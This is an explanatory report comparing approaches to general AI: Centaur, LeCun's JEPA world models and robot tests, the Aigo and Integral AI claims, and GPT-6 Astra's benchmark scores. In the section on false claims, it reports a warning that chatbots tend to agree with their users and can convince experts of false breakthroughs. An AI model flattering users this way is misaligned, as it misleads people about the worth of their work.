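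Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's results are easy to reproduce. They gave a file about the treasure hunt to five general LLMs that had not been trained on Psych-101, and measured how well the models' choices matched people's. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 (lower is better), close to Centaur's 0.51. But the file included which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which players could not know before choosing. When they removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, hardly better than random guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that general LLMs can match Centaur without this information.

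Da Pelo and colleagues' brain-scan experiment has a similar weakness. They asked LLMs to make up activity levels for 14 brain regions, and the results correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. But the instructions included an example of typical levels, so an LLM could do well by repeating the example with small changes. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and say their figure isn't comparable with Centaur's 0.37. The experiment still shows that a high correlation with brain data can easily arise without any brain-like process.

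### Human mistakes and general capability

Centaur is meant to predict people, so a perfect version would start to forget after about seven digits and would get the same logic questions wrong that most people do. Its makers would be right to count both as improvements, but someone trying to build AGI would have no reason to want either.

There is also little sign that learning from human choices made Llama more capable. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on ordinary AI benchmarks to check that fine-tuning hadn't made it worse. Its results stayed stable and improved on some tests. But the researchers weren't trying to make the model better at solving problems, and Llama already had most of Centaur's breadth.

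The two goals can even conflict. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others which found that post-training, the further training that turns a raw LLM into a useful assistant, makes LLMs match human behaviour less closely. The effect appeared across model families and sizes.

A general system would need some ability to predict people in order to work with them, and DeepMind's framework includes social cognition among its ten faculties. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a newer model that learns to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another, and does so better than Centaur. But a system could become extremely good at predicting which slot machine someone will choose without getting any better at choosing the right one itself.

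## LeCun's world-model architecture and AMI Labs

Whereas Centaur predicts what people will choose, Yann LeCun wants machines that can predict what will happen in the physical world, an ability he thinks may be the basis of common sense in people and animals. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to IBM.

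Companies now use the term "world model" for everything from robot controllers to video-game generators. LeCun uses it for something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

LeCun rejects the term AGI, so he doesn't claim to be close to it. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that human intelligence isn't general, because if it were, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence that people and animals have, which need not reach the human level. But he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, which he thinks is what most people mean by AGI. His objection to the word therefore makes little difference to the final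 goal, but it matters more for the intermediate steps. A robot with the good sense of a cat would be a success for LeCun, even though it couldn't do most human cognitive work.

### The six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a design with six modules. He calls it a position paper and says that other people had already proposed almost all of its ideas. Some of the modules have explicit parallels in psychology or neuroscience:

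| Module | What it does | Human or animal parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task | Executive control |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | The senses, with attention to what matters for the task |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts what could happen next | Kenneth Craik's 1943 theory that the mind contains a small model of reality; possibly the prefrontal cortex |
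| Cost | Measures the machine's present and expected discomfort | Pain, pleasure and hunger; the amygdala |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | The hippocampus |
| Actor | Proposes actions and chooses among them | Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2" |

The cost module has two parts. One is hard-wired and gives the machine its basic drives, such as avoiding damage or seeking company. LeCun wants this part to stay fixed so that the machine can't change its own drives and drift towards bad behaviour. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.

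Suppose a robot has to move a mug that is standing near the edge of a table. In the slow mode, it would go through these steps:

1. The perception module estimates where the mug and the table edge are.
2. The actor proposes a series of movements.
3. The world model predicts the result, for instance that the mug will fall.
4. The cost module gives a broken mug a high cost.
5. The actor adjusts the movements to lower the predicted cost, and the modules repeat steps 3 to 5 until the cost is low.
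6. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

With practice, the robot could learn a fast reaction that imitates the results of this slow planning. Soar's chunking similarly turns a worked-out solution into a rule. LeCun also suggests that people and animals have only one world-model "engine", which the configurator adapts to each task. A single engine would explain why people can concentrate on only one complex task at a time, and it would let a machine use what it learned in one task for another.

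Engineers have used much the same planning loop, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's machine differs mainly in learning its world model and part of its cost function, whereas engineers traditionally write the equations by hand. If the design works, its success may owe as much to control engineering as to psychology.

The design also had large gaps. Meta AI acknowledged in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) that nobody had worked out exactly how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, or how to use the short-term memory. The configurator is the most serious of these gaps for any claim about general intelligence, because it is the part that would let one machine switch among many tasks.

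### How JEPA learns

LeCun's research has concentrated on the world model. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun thinks this is hopeless because the earlier frames don't contain that information. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the future instead of a picture of it.

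Let x be the first part of a video and y the next part. A network called an encoder turns each part into a code, which is a list of numbers. Another network, the predictor, tries to work out the second code from the first. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the real code:

loss = |Pred(s_x) − s_y|

Here s_x and s_y are the two codes, and Pred is the predictor. Suppose the video shows a ball rolling past a tree, and the code has only two numbers, the ball's position and its speed. If the predictor outputs (5, 2) and the real code is (5.5, 2), the loss is 0.5. The code doesn't include the tree's leaves, so failing to predict them doesn't add to the loss. In a real JEPA the codes are much longer, and nobody decides in advance what each number means.

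The encoder could also cheat. If it gave every video the code (0, 0), the predictor could always answer (0, 0) and the loss would always be zero, but the code would say nothing about the video. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it:

- Contrastive methods also show the network mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video and the end of another, and train it to give them a large distance. LeCun argues against these methods because long codes may require an enormous number of mismatched pairs.
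- VICReg penalises the network if any number in the code varies too little from one video to the next. It also pushes the numbers to be independent, so that they don't all record the same thing.
- SIGReg pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, which a constant code can't have.
- Some systems produce the target code with a second encoder, a slowly updated average of the first. The training program doesn't adjust the second encoder directly to reduce the loss.

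Early JEPAs were awkward to train. *LeWorldModel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, uses only two loss terms, one for prediction and one to prevent collapse, while earlier systems used up to six. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on one processor in a few hours.

Preventing collapse ensures that the codes contain information, but not necessarily the right information. A child running into the road is hard to predict and matters much more than the leaves. For such cases, LeCun proposed giving the predictor an extra input that the system could vary to get several plausible futures, such as one with the child in the road and one without. The large robot models described below don't have this input and make a single prediction for each series of actions.

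### How much a child sees by age four

LeCun often argues that text contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works. He gave his current figures in a talk at a computer-vision conference in September 2026, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* published in Chinese. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about 1 byte a second, or 2 megabytes a second in all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. (The Chinese text has 60,000, which must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.) The total is:

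16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

For comparison, LeCun estimates that an LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of public internet text, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. At about 3 bytes per token, that is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, or about as much data as a small child has taken in through the eyes.

LeCun's argument used to sound stronger, because his figures gave the child 50 times as much data as an LLM. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second and that a child takes in 10^15 bytes in total, against 2 × 10^13 bytes for an LLM. He has since cut his estimate for the eyes by a factor of ten, and the quantity of text has grown, so the child's lead has almost disappeared. If the totals are about equal, a child's better understanding of the physical world has to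 come from the kind of data or the way the child learns from it, not the amount.

The usual reply is that most visual data is redundant. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count but learns almost nothing after the first few seconds. LeCun's answer, which Le (2025) summarises in *Model Distillation*, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A network can learn to predict one part of a video from another only if the parts are related, so it could learn nothing from random static.

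LeCun is right that some redundancy is necessary, but the reply still undermines his comparison because bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. The thousandth hour of seeing the same bedroom adds as many bytes as the first, while a page of text about volcanoes adds very few and may be entirely new. Blind children also learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data in his total, although touch and hearing may teach them many of the same things.

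Evolution is another problem for the comparison. Transformer notes that babies a few minutes old already prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns, so they don't start from nothing. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, far too little to hold a lifetime's worth of video, but a few inherited biases about where to look and what to expect could greatly reduce the experience a child needs. LeCun's design also has inborn drives, although he expects the machine to learn most of its knowledge of the world by observation.

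In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model is still far less capable than a four-year-old. This is a rough test and not an entirely fair one, since short internet clips are a poor substitute for one continuous life in which a child can pick things up and drop them. But it shows that a large amount of video isn't enough by itself.

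### World models inside language models

LeCun also objects that a pure LLM doesn't search for a series of actions that would reach a goal. He accepts that some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, but considers this a very primitive kind of search. He thinks a machine should search among abstract representations of states of the world instead of strings of words.

Evidence is mixed on whether LLMs form world models anyway. The Othello network formed a usable picture of the board, while the New York network's map contained many impossible streets. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, adds that the New York network did very badly when it had to take a detour.

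How the network handles detours matters more than its strange map, because LeCun wants a world model to predict the results of unfamiliar actions. Someone with a correct map can find another way around a closed street. Training on normal taxi routes may not have required the network to learn how all the streets connect. In Othello, a single wrong square can change which moves are legal, so training pushed the network harder to represent the whole board correctly.

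Both networks were small and learned from one narrow kind of data, so neither result settles what today's largest LLMs have inside them.

Even a good world model might not lead to general intelligence. A crow, for example, may predict very well how objects fall but be unable to follow a legal argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom 蒋 quotes, says researchers don't know what a world model should include, or whether an internal model of physical reality would make a machine's intelligence general.

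### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of LeCun's approach on real robots. The researchers first hid parts of videos and trained an encoder, with up to 1 billion parameters, alongside a predictor that predicted representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. The video included failed attempts and had no labels for the tasks the robot was attempting.

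Researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, using objects it hadn't seen. A person gives the system a photograph of the goal. The system tries hundreds of possible movements in the world model, keeps those whose predicted code is closest to the photograph's code, and tries variations on them. After several rounds, the arm makes one movement and the system starts again.

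The comparison system, Octo, imitates recorded demonstrations. These are the average success rates in the two laboratories, with 10 attempts at each task in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
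| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data. V-JEPA 2's predictor trained on about 23,000 recorded attempts, while Octo trained on more than a million. But in testing there were only 20 attempts per task, so a gap of 10 percentage points is a difference of two attempts.

The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. In one laboratory, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and completed the task 80% of the time with a cup and 50% with a box. This supports LeCun's view that predicting codes is more practical than predicting pictures. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting codes, because the two systems also differed in size and training data, and V-JEPA 2 could consider ten times as many movements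 in each round.

V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers divided the work into steps in advance by supplying two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also had to try different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2 planned only one movement ahead.

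V-JEPA 2 tests only part of the 2022 design. It has perception, a world model, a simple cost (the distance from the goal) and a way to choose actions, but no configurator, critic or inborn drives.

### RoboJEPA and H-JEPA

Two papers from October 2026 address some of these weaknesses. The first, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meta, though French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) treats it as AMI's work. It describes world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2's predictor had.

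They found that the error in the models' predictions followed a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

As in the law for LLMs, C is computing and E is the error that always remains. The new constant, γ, lets the rate of improvement change as computing grows. The law correctly predicted the quality of models much larger than those used to fit it.

Models with lower error also controlled robots better. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters and a large training budget succeeded on simulated tasks that required handling objects and planning beyond the obvious next move. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

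RoboJEPA supports LeCun's approach but makes the contrast with scaling less clear, because its basic design comes partly from a theory of how people and animals think but its improvement comes from more computing power. The choice of encoder also mattered, as Zholus and colleagues got predictable scaling with a newer version of V-JEPA's encoder but not with V-JEPA 2's.

The second paper, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), comes from AMI and New York University, and LeCun is a co-author. It implements the hierarchy he proposed in 2022. Someone travelling to another city plans to reach the station before deciding where to put each foot. H-JEPA similarly plans with a stack of world models. The top model predicts furthest ahead in the least detail, and its predictions become goals for the model below. The lowest model selects the actual movements.

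The researchers tried it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze:

| Levels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One | 18% |
| Two | 39% |
| Three | 73% |
| Four | 63% |

The researchers also ran ablations to find out why the hierarchy helped. When the three-level system judged its progress with the top level's code but didn't divide the journey into stages, it succeeded only 22% of the time. A version that divided the journey but used the same code at every level did better, succeeding a little over half as often as H-JEPA. The best results therefore needed both the stages and the more abstract codes.

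Zhang and colleagues found that the codes at the higher levels kept the robot's position in the maze but lost most of the detail about its legs. Nobody had specified this. Leg positions change too quickly to predict far ahead, so they were of little use to the upper levels.

The H-JEPA and HRM papers both cite slower activity in the brain's higher regions as inspiration. HRM's hierarchy added only about 3 points in ARC Prize's tests, while H-JEPA's added 55 on the maze. A hierarchy probably helps more with tasks that have long stages made up of short movements, such as walking through a maze, than with tasks that don't, such as filling in a coloured grid. The maze result is some of the best evidence for a brain-inspired feature, because the researchers removed the hierarchy and measured how much performance fell.

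The benefit was less clear elsewhere. Using three levels worked badly on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The upper levels also didn't learn to drop fast-changing details in object-handling tasks. The researchers extended H-JEPA to videos of real robots, but they evaluated its plans against recorded data and didn't let it control a robot.

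None of this shows that JEPA is ahead of LLMs overall. The forecasting site FutureSearch describes a paper from late October 2026 in which a JEPA with 109 million parameters beat Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM hundreds of times larger. But the test was a custom measure of how well the models' internal representations aligned, not a recognised benchmark, and Qwen2.5 was far from the best LLM available.

LeCun himself has suggested a more demanding comparison, with a ten-year-old who can clear the table and load the dishwasher almost without instruction the first time someone asks. He says no AI can do the same. V-JEPA 2 can't either, since it needs photographs of the intermediate steps to move a single cup.

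## Aigo and Integral AI: company claims of a direct route

Voss's company Aigo and the Tokyo start-up Integral AI both say their systems follow human cognition and lead directly to AGI. Both target the same weakness in LLMs, the lack of continual learning. They claim more than LeCun's collaborators do, but publish much less. LeCun's collaborators publish their robots' success rates, so outsiders can see how often an arm failed to grasp a box.

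### Voss's case against language models

In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Voss defines AGI as a computer system that can teach itself, incrementally and in real time, to do any cognitive task a competent person can do. He then argues that each letter of "GPT" stands for a fault. The models are generative, so they make up answers from both good and bad training data. They are pretrained, so developers can update them only with another long and expensive training run. They are also transformers, which learn by backpropagation, a method that traces errors back through the network and adjusts its connections. Voss says this method requires all the data in advance.

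He considers the usual remedies inadequate because a long prompt or a searchable database gives the model new information without changing the model itself, and further training can make it forget things it knew. He also worries that errors add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete eight steps without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66).

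The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, and the result depends heavily on the assumed success rate per step. At 99.5% per step, the model completes all eight steps 96% of the time. Voss also overstates the problem with backpropagation, which a program can apply after each example. The hard part is preventing new learning from overwriting what the model learned earlier.

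His own definition concerns what a system can learn to do and doesn't specify where it must store what it learns, so an LLM that kept new knowledge in a database could qualify if it used that knowledge as well as a person would. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories shows a real weakness in 2025, but doesn't show that the weakness is permanent.

### How Aigo's system works

Voss calls his design an integrated neuro-symbolic architecture (INSA), meaning it combines pattern recognition with explicit concepts. Its central component is a knowledge graph, a web of linked entries that the program keeps in the computer's main memory. Each entry is a list of features. In an example from Voss and Jovanović, the system stores what it perceives of one dog in an entry for Rover, which links to "dog", which links to "animal". An entry can gain features as the system learns, whereas the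 lists of numbers that represent words in an LLM have a fixed length.

The system takes in one sentence or idea at a time and doesn't use backpropagation. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, Voss says it checks whether it understands the input, whether the input makes sense and whether it contradicts anything already in the graph. It can then ask a question or do research. If someone says that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and then that she only wants a cat, the system should drop the dog and keep the cat.

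Soar and ACT-R have separate memories for different purposes. Voss and Jovanović think AGI needs closer integration, so Aigo uses one graph for everything, with the currently active entries serving as short-term memory. They report that a million searches took 0.45 seconds in Aigo's graph and 747 seconds in Neo4j, an external graph database. This speed difference is a good reason to keep the graph inside the program, but it isn't evidence of intelligence.

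Voss copies human cognition selectively and welcomes advantages people lack, such as a photographic memory and built-in maths. He and Jovanović also argue that an AGI could manage with poor senses and little dexterity, as Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking did. The goal is a system that runs on one ordinary computer and can learn any cognitive task an educated remote worker could, with no extra material, help or time.

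### Aigo's published results

Aigo's main published result is a test it ran in August 2023. The company gave 419 simple statements to GPT-4, Claude 2 and its own system, then asked each 737 questions. Aigo's system started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red". It scored 88.89%, compared with 35.33% for Claude 2 and less than 1% for GPT-4.

The length of the test probably explains GPT-4's score. The version Aigo used could handle 8,000 tokens at once. If each statement, question and answer took about 10 tokens, the whole test would take about 19,000, so GPT-4 would have lost the early statements. Claude 2 could handle 100,000 tokens, so its low score is better evidence that LLMs of the time were bad at keeping track of many small facts and corrections. But Aigo ran the test and judged the answers itself, by what it called a reasonable human standard, and it reported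 no scores for people. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are also both more than three years old.

The result also comes from an earlier version of Aigo's system, which in 2023 still contained hand-written rules, many of them for call centres. Voss says the company has since removed all these rules and restored vision. The 88.89% therefore doesn't measure how well the new system learns without the rules.

Voss says the new system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, and that the team is now working toward the level of a five-year-old. He says this took less than 10 person-years of work and no spending on cloud training. About half the team are what he calls "AI psychologists", who write the system's lessons and tests. He expects it to learn increasingly on its own until it can study science at graduate level. The company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and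 with standard cognitive tests, but Voss gives no scores.

Voss and Jovanović reasonably object that most AI benchmarks require specialised skills or wide knowledge, which an early general system shouldn't need. Tests for children avoid much of this problem. FeedBagel's *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of six cognitive tasks, with results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in three countries and from AI models that handle both images and text. If Aigo's system reaches the level of a five-year-old, researchers could compare it with real children of that age. Voss and Jovanović themselves recommended that outsiders design the tests, so that a company doesn't test only what its system can already do.

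### Integral AI's announcement

Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, who both used to work at Google, founded Integral AI in 2021. When Integral AI announced its "AGI-capable model" on 8 December 2025, it gave three criteria for AGI:

- The system teaches itself new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help.
- It masters them without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
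- It uses no more energy in learning a skill than a person would.

Many people would fail the definition's safety criterion, since nearly everyone burns something while learning to cook. But the definition sets no minimum number of skills, so a robot that taught itself three household chores safely and with little energy might pass. "AGI-capable" is also ambiguous. Integral AI called the model "still in its infancy", which suggests that the company meant a design that could grow into an AGI.

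Danaylov's sympathetic introduction to an interview, *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), outlines how Integral AI's design is supposed to learn. The model compresses its experience into concepts and uses them to predict what will happen. It plans, then produces its own training data by acting. It then "dreams" to consolidate its memories, and updates its connection strengths without losing old skills. If this works, it would solve the problem that Voss thinks backpropagation can't solve. The company's comparison of the design to the neocortex is less informative, because most neural networks also have layers that build complex features out of simple ones.

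*The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, an unsigned blog post, describes three demonstrations by Integral AI. In one, an agent explores a simulated house and answers questions such as whether someone left a laptop there. In another, a program recognises an object from a few patches of a picture. In the third, a model solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, first by slow search and later by quick reactions. According to the post, other researchers had already built systems that did similar things, and Integral AI had provided no paper, code or energy figures.

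Integral AI also said that robots had acquired new skills in real environments without human supervision. Three months later, *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, described more modest work. Since 2021 the company had worked with the car-parts maker Denso on robots that learn by watching demonstrations. The "next step" was a robot that could be told to make a coffee and teach itself how. Both accounts could be true, since the earlier robots may have taught themselves simpler skills, but Integral AI hasn't specified which skills they learned.

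Integral AI planned to launch its Genesis model later in 2026. It had already used the name for a platform in February 2025, according to *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025). By early December 2026, it didn't appear to have released the model or published any outside test of it.

### The six questions

| Question | Aigo | Integral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Its founder's: learn any cognitive task a competent person can do | Its own three criteria, with no minimum number of skills |
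| Resemblance | Concepts, self-monitoring, lessons in a child's order | Layers of abstraction, "dreaming" |
| Verification | Company scored its own test | No published scores |
| Cause | No published ablation | No published ablation |
| Breadth | Questions about simple facts | Three demonstrations and unspecified robot skills |
| Comparison | GPT-4 and Claude 2, in 2023 | None |

The question about cause would be fairly easy to investigate. Aigo could give the same lessons to an LLM with an ordinary database and see whether it learned as much. If it did, the lessons would explain the learning. Integral AI could switch off the "dreaming" and measure how much the model forgot.

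Both companies could also try ARC-AGI-3, since its games need no specialised knowledge. AGI Society notes that ARC Prize independently tested GPT-6 Astra on it. Neither Aigo nor Integral AI appears to have a published score.

### False claims and unchecked claims

Outsiders can sometimes show that a company's claim is false. A company called Prothean Systems said that its program had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. A programmer who blogs as aphyr checked this against the benchmark's documentation, which lists 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has no set of 400 evaluation tasks, but ARC-AGI-1 does, so Prothean may have confused the two. Prothean also claimed that ARC-AGI-2 had no training data, and its instructions for checking the result pointed to a web address that didn't exist.

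aphyr then read the code of Prothean's online demonstration. One feature was supposed to connect two concepts by their meaning, but it used this formula:

similarity = ((letters in first + letters in second) mod 10) / 10

"Mod 10" keeps only the last digit of the total. "King" and "queen" have nine letters between them, so their similarity is 0.9, the same as for "king" and "spoon". Comparing "happy" with itself gives a total of ten letters, so the similarity is 0.

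Prothean hadn't published the code needed to repeat its result, so the demonstration doesn't show everything the company had built. But the claim about the 400 tasks is false whatever the unpublished program can do. Prothean may have believed the claim. aphyr suspects that LLMs produced much of the company's material, and warns that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which can convince even experts that they have made a breakthrough.

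Nobody has refuted Aigo or Integral AI in this way. Their main claims concern systems that outsiders can't use, so the claims could be true. But an announcement alone is weak evidence, because a company can make one without a working design. Suppose 1,000 companies are trying to build AGI and only one has a design that will work. If that company and 100 of the others announce a breakthrough, any given announcement has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. If all 101 then take a private test, and the working design passes along with 1 in 100 of the rest, two companies remain, each with an even chance of being the right one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good test should change a reader's opinion much more than an announcement.

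### Secrecy and fundraising

Both companies have ordinary reasons for withholding their technology. Voss says Aigo will release its technology to the public once it has fully validated that the system learns and thinks safely and reliably. Before that, it plans exclusive partnerships with leading companies in various industries. Tarifi's company says it needs money to scale up its model and prepare it for release. An unpublished design may also be the most valuable asset of a firm with 12 or 15 employees.

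A company can keep its design secret and still let others test it. ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet without seeing how they work. A company that didn't want to connect its system to the internet could let an examiner bring sealed tasks to its office.

Fundraising also affects what companies announce. Integral AI had raised about $5.5 million by March 2026, less than 1% of what LeCun's AMI Labs raised, and was looking for another $10 million. Voss ends his roadmap by saying that Aigo wants a strategic partner. Prothean also said it was looking for investors, according to aphyr. A small company without a famous product needs to get investors' attention, and claiming a direct route to AGI is more likely to do that than reporting a modest result. Founders can believe their claims and still have a financial reason to announce them early. Journalists also tend to cover the boldest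 claims, so the public hears less about companies that wait for results.

The need for money can also slow research. In a talk transcribed by FindTube, Voss says his first AI company ended up with investors who didn't share his goal of human-level AI, so he and his colleagues sold it. Aigo later put its research aside to build customer-service software, which Intel says companies such as 1-800-Flowers used. Voss says the commercial version has earned more than $100 million. This history helps explain why 20 years of work has produced so few published results. The sales show that customers found the software useful, but they aren't evidence of general intelligence, because the software relied on hand-written rules.

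### A test for each company

One could test Voss's goal by comparing Aigo's system with remote workers. After Aigo has frozen its software, outside examiners would invent 20 small desk jobs, such as handling insurance claims under made-up rules. The system and a group of educated adults would get the same manuals and number of hours. Partway through, the examiners would change some of the rules, as real employers do. They would then score everyone on new cases, and retest them on the earlier jobs a week later to see what they had forgotten. To meet Voss's standard, the system should do about as well as a typical worker on nearly all the jobs. An LLM agent should take the same test. The examiners would also measure each system's electricity use, because Voss promises an AGI that runs on a single computer.

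Integral AI's definition calls for testing a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Outsiders would choose ten chores and give the robot no recordings of anyone doing them. For a fair comparison, human beginners would learn the same chores by remotely controlling an identical robot. Examiners would record how long each learner took to become reliable and count everything it spilled or broke while learning.

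Both kinds of learner would use the same motors, so the energy comparison could leave those out and count only the robot's computers and the person's brain:

energy = power × time

If a beginner needed three hours to learn a chore, a 20-watt brain would use 60 watt-hours, which a 600-watt computer would use in six minutes. If the person's whole body is counted, at about 100 watts, the computer would have half an hour. Integral AI would have to say which comparison it means and whether it counts earlier learning. By the age of 20, a person's brain has used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A comparison that includes the energy used to train the model beforehand should also include that energy.

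## GPT-6 Astra: the scaling-based system for comparison

Aigo compared its system with GPT-4 and Claude 2, and Integral AI published no comparison. That isn't enough to support a claim to be the closest to AGI, which requires beating the strongest system available, however it was built. In September 2026 the obvious candidate was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model on which Brockman and Huang based their statements that AGI had arrived.

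### How strong Astra was

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's own test results beside those of other companies' models. Four of them are:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best listed model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level maths) | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using desktop software) | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
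| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (hard academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra led on most of the benchmarks OpenAI listed, but indexes that combine many benchmarks disagreed about which model was ahead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the research group Epoch AI's index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to OpenAI's own page.

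Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as its model for the hardest projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra on the index and ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2. It leads Fable 5.2 by 79 to 75 on a preliminary test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Anyone who claims in December 2026 to be closest to AGI therefore has to beat these two models as well as September's GPT-6 Astra.

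### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, AGI Society checked Astra against the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Astra had direct results on many recent benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3 and the four in the table above. It also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

For two of the older proposals, the society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. These were Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. The society's survey also includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. The society notes that nobody had directly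 tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

Many of the AGI Society's leaders have worked on alternatives to LLMs. The society's *Leadership & Board* lists Goertzel, who led OpenCog, as chair and Pei Wang, who created NARS, as vice chair. Its annual AGI Conference covers cognitive architectures, reinforcement learning and systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Invezz (2026) reports that the 2026 programme had sessions on these hybrid systems and on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input.

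So the society has some reason to doubt that an LLM got there first. But its comparison relies on scores from ARC Prize and OpenAI that anyone can check, and the society counts those scores as evidence of several components of general intelligence.

### What happened when Astra kept its reasoning

Astra's most discussed result is on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading system scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize ran Astra on private games with two harnesses.

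The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own settings. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it shortens a long conversation instead of cutting off the start, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

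| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on its lowest setting with the adapter than on its highest setting without it. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

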